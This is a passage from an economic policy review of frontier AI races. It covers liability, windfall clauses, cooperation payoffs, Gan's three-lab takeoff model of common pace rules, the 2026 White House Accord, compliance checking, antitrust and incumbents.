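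Even the right level of liability does not stop the rush. It corrects the two firms' joint incentives, but each can still gain by taking customers from the other. With m at 0.8, both launch early even though liability is already 5. Raising liability above about 6.2 would end the rush, but it would also make firms too cautious in other cases. For example, if the only available test caught 60 percent of unsafe systems, a single firm would shelve systems with a risk between 29 and 33 percent, although society would want it to test them and release those that passed.

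Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that liability also has a practical limit. A company cannot pay more than it has, so it may give too little weight to disasters whose damages would far exceed its assets.

Developers may also disagree with the regulator about the risk. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) find in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that taxes can't produce the best outcome when the regulator does not know what developers believe. For example, suppose a launch is worth 1 to its developer, an unsafe system does harm of 20, and the regulator puts the risk at 10 percent. The regulator then expects harm of 2, more than the launch is worth to the developer. But a developer that must pay for any harm and puts the risk at 1 percent expects to pay only 0.2, so it launches.

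The regulator could deter this developer by raising the charge above 100. But a developer that shares the regulator's view would then refuse to launch even after tests lowered its estimate to 2 percent, when the expected harm is only 0.4. No single charge suits both developers, and the regulator can't tell which one it faces.

Guerreiro and colleagues instead propose a two-stage decision. The regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to release or needs a limited trial. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. The regulator does not have to know what the developer believes, but it needs a good estimate of its own.

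### Making the prize smaller

A rule can also reduce what a firm gains by being first. In Qi's example, lowering m from 0.7 to 0.55 would delay the first launch from 0.38 to 1.05. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models, which would give customers alternatives to the leader's product. But Qi argues that if a trailing firm is about to give its model away, the leader may launch sooner to earn what it can before then. Also, nobody can recall an open-weight model that turns out to be unsafe.

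Bova, Müller and Harack's *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies an agreement in which developers promise to donate much of any extremely large profits from AI. It adds this agreement to Armstrong and colleagues' model of teams that cut safety to win. Donations narrow the gap between winning and losing, so teams have less reason to take risks.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with an enmity of 0.5 and a capability range of 2, and suppose that each values a donation at 80 percent of money it keeps. Bova and colleagues' formulas give these results:

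| Share of the prize donated | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff of each team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23% | 0.58 |
| Half | 13% | 0.67 |
| All | 0% | 0.80 |

The teams do best by pledging to give away the whole prize, because a disaster would leave them with nothing to keep. The benefit of pledging grows with the danger of the race. With five teams and an enmity of 1, each team would gain from the pledge even if it valued a donated dollar only 7 percent as much as a dollar it kept.

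Bova and colleagues have the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that nobody gives up the prize alone. But this lets a single developer block the agreement. The clause would also be hard to enforce, since a company that had just won an enormous prize might be powerful enough to resist the courts. The model leaves out the possibility that investors might not fund the research if they expected no share of the prize.

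### When firms would keep an agreement

Askell and colleagues reduce the decision to cooperate to a comparison of expected payoffs. If p is the chance that the rival cooperates, a firm cooperates when

p × (payoff if both cooperate) + (1 − p) × (payoff if only it cooperates)

is greater than

p × (payoff if only it defects) + (1 − p) × (payoff if both defect)

A developer has more reason to cooperate when it trusts its rival to cooperate, when both would gain a lot by cooperating, when it would lose little by cooperating alone, when it would gain little by cheating, and when everyone would do badly if nobody cooperated.

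In the safety example with m at 0.8, the four payoffs are 0.44, 0.224, 0.456 and 0.34. With these payoffs, a firm would launch early even if it were certain its rival would wait. A fine for launching an untested system lowers both payoffs from launching early, so the firms need less trust in each other.

| Fine | Chance of the rival waiting at which a firm would wait too |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | No chance is high enough |
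| 0.05 | Above 66% |
| 0.08 | Above 36% |
| 0.12 | Any |

A fine of 0.12 is about a quarter of what each firm earns when both wait. With the fine in place, both would wait, so neither would pay it and each would earn 0.44 instead of 0.34. Both should therefore welcome the rule. But if inspectors caught only one in three violations, the fine would need to rise to about 0.35, or four-fifths of the 0.44.

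Industries sometimes try to regulate themselves. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a programme of the US chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and has a better reputation for making its members safer. They suggest the institute may do better because a government regulator can monitor its programme and impose meaningful penalties.

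### How much a common rule could slow development

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of what a shared rule could achieve. Its model covers the speed of development, not release dates. It includes three labs during a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

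Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. Computing power doubles every six months. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three labs, and the danger grows with capability but falls as safety knowledge builds up. If there is no catastrophe, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that finishes a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times that rival's chance of winning it.

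A lab slows down by another month only if the delay reduces the risk enough to be worth the cost. The cost has two parts. Discounting takes 0.25 percent of the lab's expected payoff, and worse odds of winning the prize take another 2.5 percent. The lab also bears only a third of the damage its speed does, because the other two labs lose as much as it does. It therefore waits only if a month's delay lowers the total hazard by at least

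3 × (0.25 + 2.5) = 8.25 percentage points

A rule that slowed all the labs together would not change any lab's odds of winning, and the labs would weigh the whole hazard when deciding whether to accept it. They would therefore accept a delay that lowered the hazard by only 0.25 points.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
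| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A research share of 0.06 percent would delay progress rather than stop it. If computing power keeps doubling every six months, after 69 months that share will be more than a lab's entire capacity at the start. The delay would be much longer if growth in computing power slowed.

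Gan then splits the extra risk from racing between the contest for the prize and the shared hazard. The contest's share depends on which is removed first, because bearing only a third of the damage triples the contest's effect. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab is first made to count all the hazard it creates, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Gan averages the two shares and attributes 65 percent of the extra risk to the contest.

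If one lab alone cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves.

Labs in this model would also slow to the pace of the common rule if each immediately published all its capability findings. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up every lab, so each would weigh the full danger against the full gain. News that a rival is ahead, by contrast, can speed up a race because the rival keeps its lead. But Gan acknowledges that real publication comes with delays, that labs would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could use the findings.

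These numbers describe a scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that racing labs use half their computing power for research, and chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The model therefore does not predict that a race would take 18 months or show that the contest is this strong. If takeoff took less than about 13 months, no strength of contest would make labs use half their computing power for research.

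With a lower assumed risk of 25 percent in a race, the common rule reduces the risk to 4 percent, and the contest accounts on average for 44 percent of the gap instead of 65 percent. The labs' payoffs leave out their sales during takeoff, the benefits to customers and the harm to everyone else, so the common rule is best for the three labs but not necessarily for society.

### The White House Accord

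On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Gan, each company is to set up internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee. The Accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not mention speed.

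Gan concludes that the Accord would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much by speeding up. It could make the race safer if audits led labs to do more safety work, but labs would offset some of the added safety by going faster. In the model, raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk in a race from 75 to 54 percent, while capability research rises from 50 to 75 percent of computing power. If a common rule also covered capability research, the risk would be 4 percent.

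This may underestimate how much audits can affect launch dates. In the safety example with m at 0.7, a firm finishes its tests if it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will do the same. An auditor who confirmed that both were testing could give them that confidence, with no need for penalties. But the Accord does not require companies to publish audit results, and an audit can't reassure rivals who never hear about it. At m = 0.8, confidence alone would not be enough.

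### Limits on risk and capability

Gan cites Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for the objection that a lab that slows its research may lose its commercial lead to a rival. A common rule resolves this objection if it covers the rivals that could take the lead.

A rule could limit the risk each company creates, rather than set a pace. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, outside assessors estimate that risk and the government caps it. Gan reports that the project expects this to cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent. That estimate is a judgement, not a result of Gan's model.

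A lab that reached such a cap early could not go further until it had made its models safer, so the labs would compete on safety as well as speed. That would be useful if the assessors rejected weak evidence, but if they accepted it, the labs would have a new reason to rush their safety work.

A model's capabilities might be easier to measure than its danger, so a government could limit capability instead and raise the limit as safeguards improved. But a lab could then hold down its scores on the chosen tests while making its models more capable in ways the tests didn't measure, and the race would continue.

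### Checking that everyone complies

Rules differ greatly in how easy they are to check. Anyone can see whether a company has launched a model before an agreed date. Confirming that it finished a set of tests requires an inspector with access to the company. A limit on research is even harder to check, because the same chips can serve customers, run safety experiments and train more capable models, and a company could mislabel its capability research.

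Cheating is also tempting when everyone else complies. In Gan's model, if one of three evenly matched labs secretly got six months ahead, its chance of winning the prize would rise from 33 to 44 percent. Inspectors therefore have to look inside companies between launches, because a rule about releases alone would not cover a lab that used a powerful unreleased model to build the next one.

### Antitrust law

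Competitors that agree on release dates may break antitrust law, which forbids companies to restrict competition in ways that harm customers. In the two-developer example with older models on sale, an agreement to launch after six months instead of racing would be ordinary collusion, because each firm would earn 102 instead of 88 while customers would wait five months longer for the first new model, with no improvement in quality or safety.

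In Qi's example, an agreement to wait also raises profits, but customers get a much better model and society suffers less harm. Because the companies profit in both cases, a court would have to look at what they did with the extra time to tell the cases apart.

An agreement on a test or safety standard is easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement on a release date. Gan cites US Justice Department guidance under which courts assess certain research ventures and standard-setting activities by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. This is not a general exemption. The law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that even the regular meetings planned under the Accord may raise antitrust concerns.

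Companies could reduce the risk by giving their launch plans to an auditor or regulator instead of to each other. If a government set the rule, the companies would not need an agreement. They might still lobby for longer delays than safety required, so the regulator would need its own evidence of what the extra time achieved.

### Developers outside the agreement

A rule that doesn't cover every developer may still work, depending on what the outsiders would do. Critics often object that such a rule will fail, especially if it leaves out developers in China. With Qi's payoffs, a rule can leave out one firm but not two, as with the promises to wait. If two of three firms must wait until 2.64, the third improves its model until 2.40, and the other two earn almost exactly what they would have earned in the race, 0.107 each.

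One developer outside the agreement does more damage when the danger comes from development itself. In Gan's model of three labs, the risk is 6 percent if all of them follow the common rule, about 39 percent if one keeps spending half its computing power on capability research, and 75 percent if none comply. Two labs that complied without the third would still lower the risk a lot, but they would probably lose the prize. This makes it difficult for a government to bind its own companies unless it expects foreign rivals to slow down too.

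A country can apply a release rule to foreign companies by making it a condition of sale. The EU's AI Act works this way, but Qi notes that firms can still release earlier elsewhere. Conditions of sale also don't control research abroad or open-weight models that people download from other countries.

### Do the rules protect incumbents?

Large developers often help to write the rules, which gives smaller ones a reason to be suspicious. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. A rule that a company supports may still be good for the public, because a race can hurt companies too, but a company will prefer rules that burden its rivals more than itself.

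Compliance costs are one way this can happen. In Qi's example with four firms, the race leaves the leader and the followers with about 0.07 each. If safety tests cost every firm 0.08, one firm would have to leave, and the other three would then have about 0.11 each, enough to cover the tests. A new developer would probably give up before a large company that could pay for the tests out of its other business. Qi might count the exit as a benefit, since the first launch in Qi's model comes later when there are fewer firms. But in the earlier three-firm example, an extra competitor could also delay the first launch, so safety is a weak reason to accept a rule that drives out smaller developers. A regulator could instead pay for the tests itself, or require them only for models above a certain capability level.

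The form of the rule matters too. If every lab had to cut research to the same share of its computing power, the labs would finish in the same order and the leader would keep its lead. A limit on capability would let trailing labs continue at full speed until they reached it. This would be fairer to them, but the leader would have less reason to sign, and more labs would be close together when the limit next rose.
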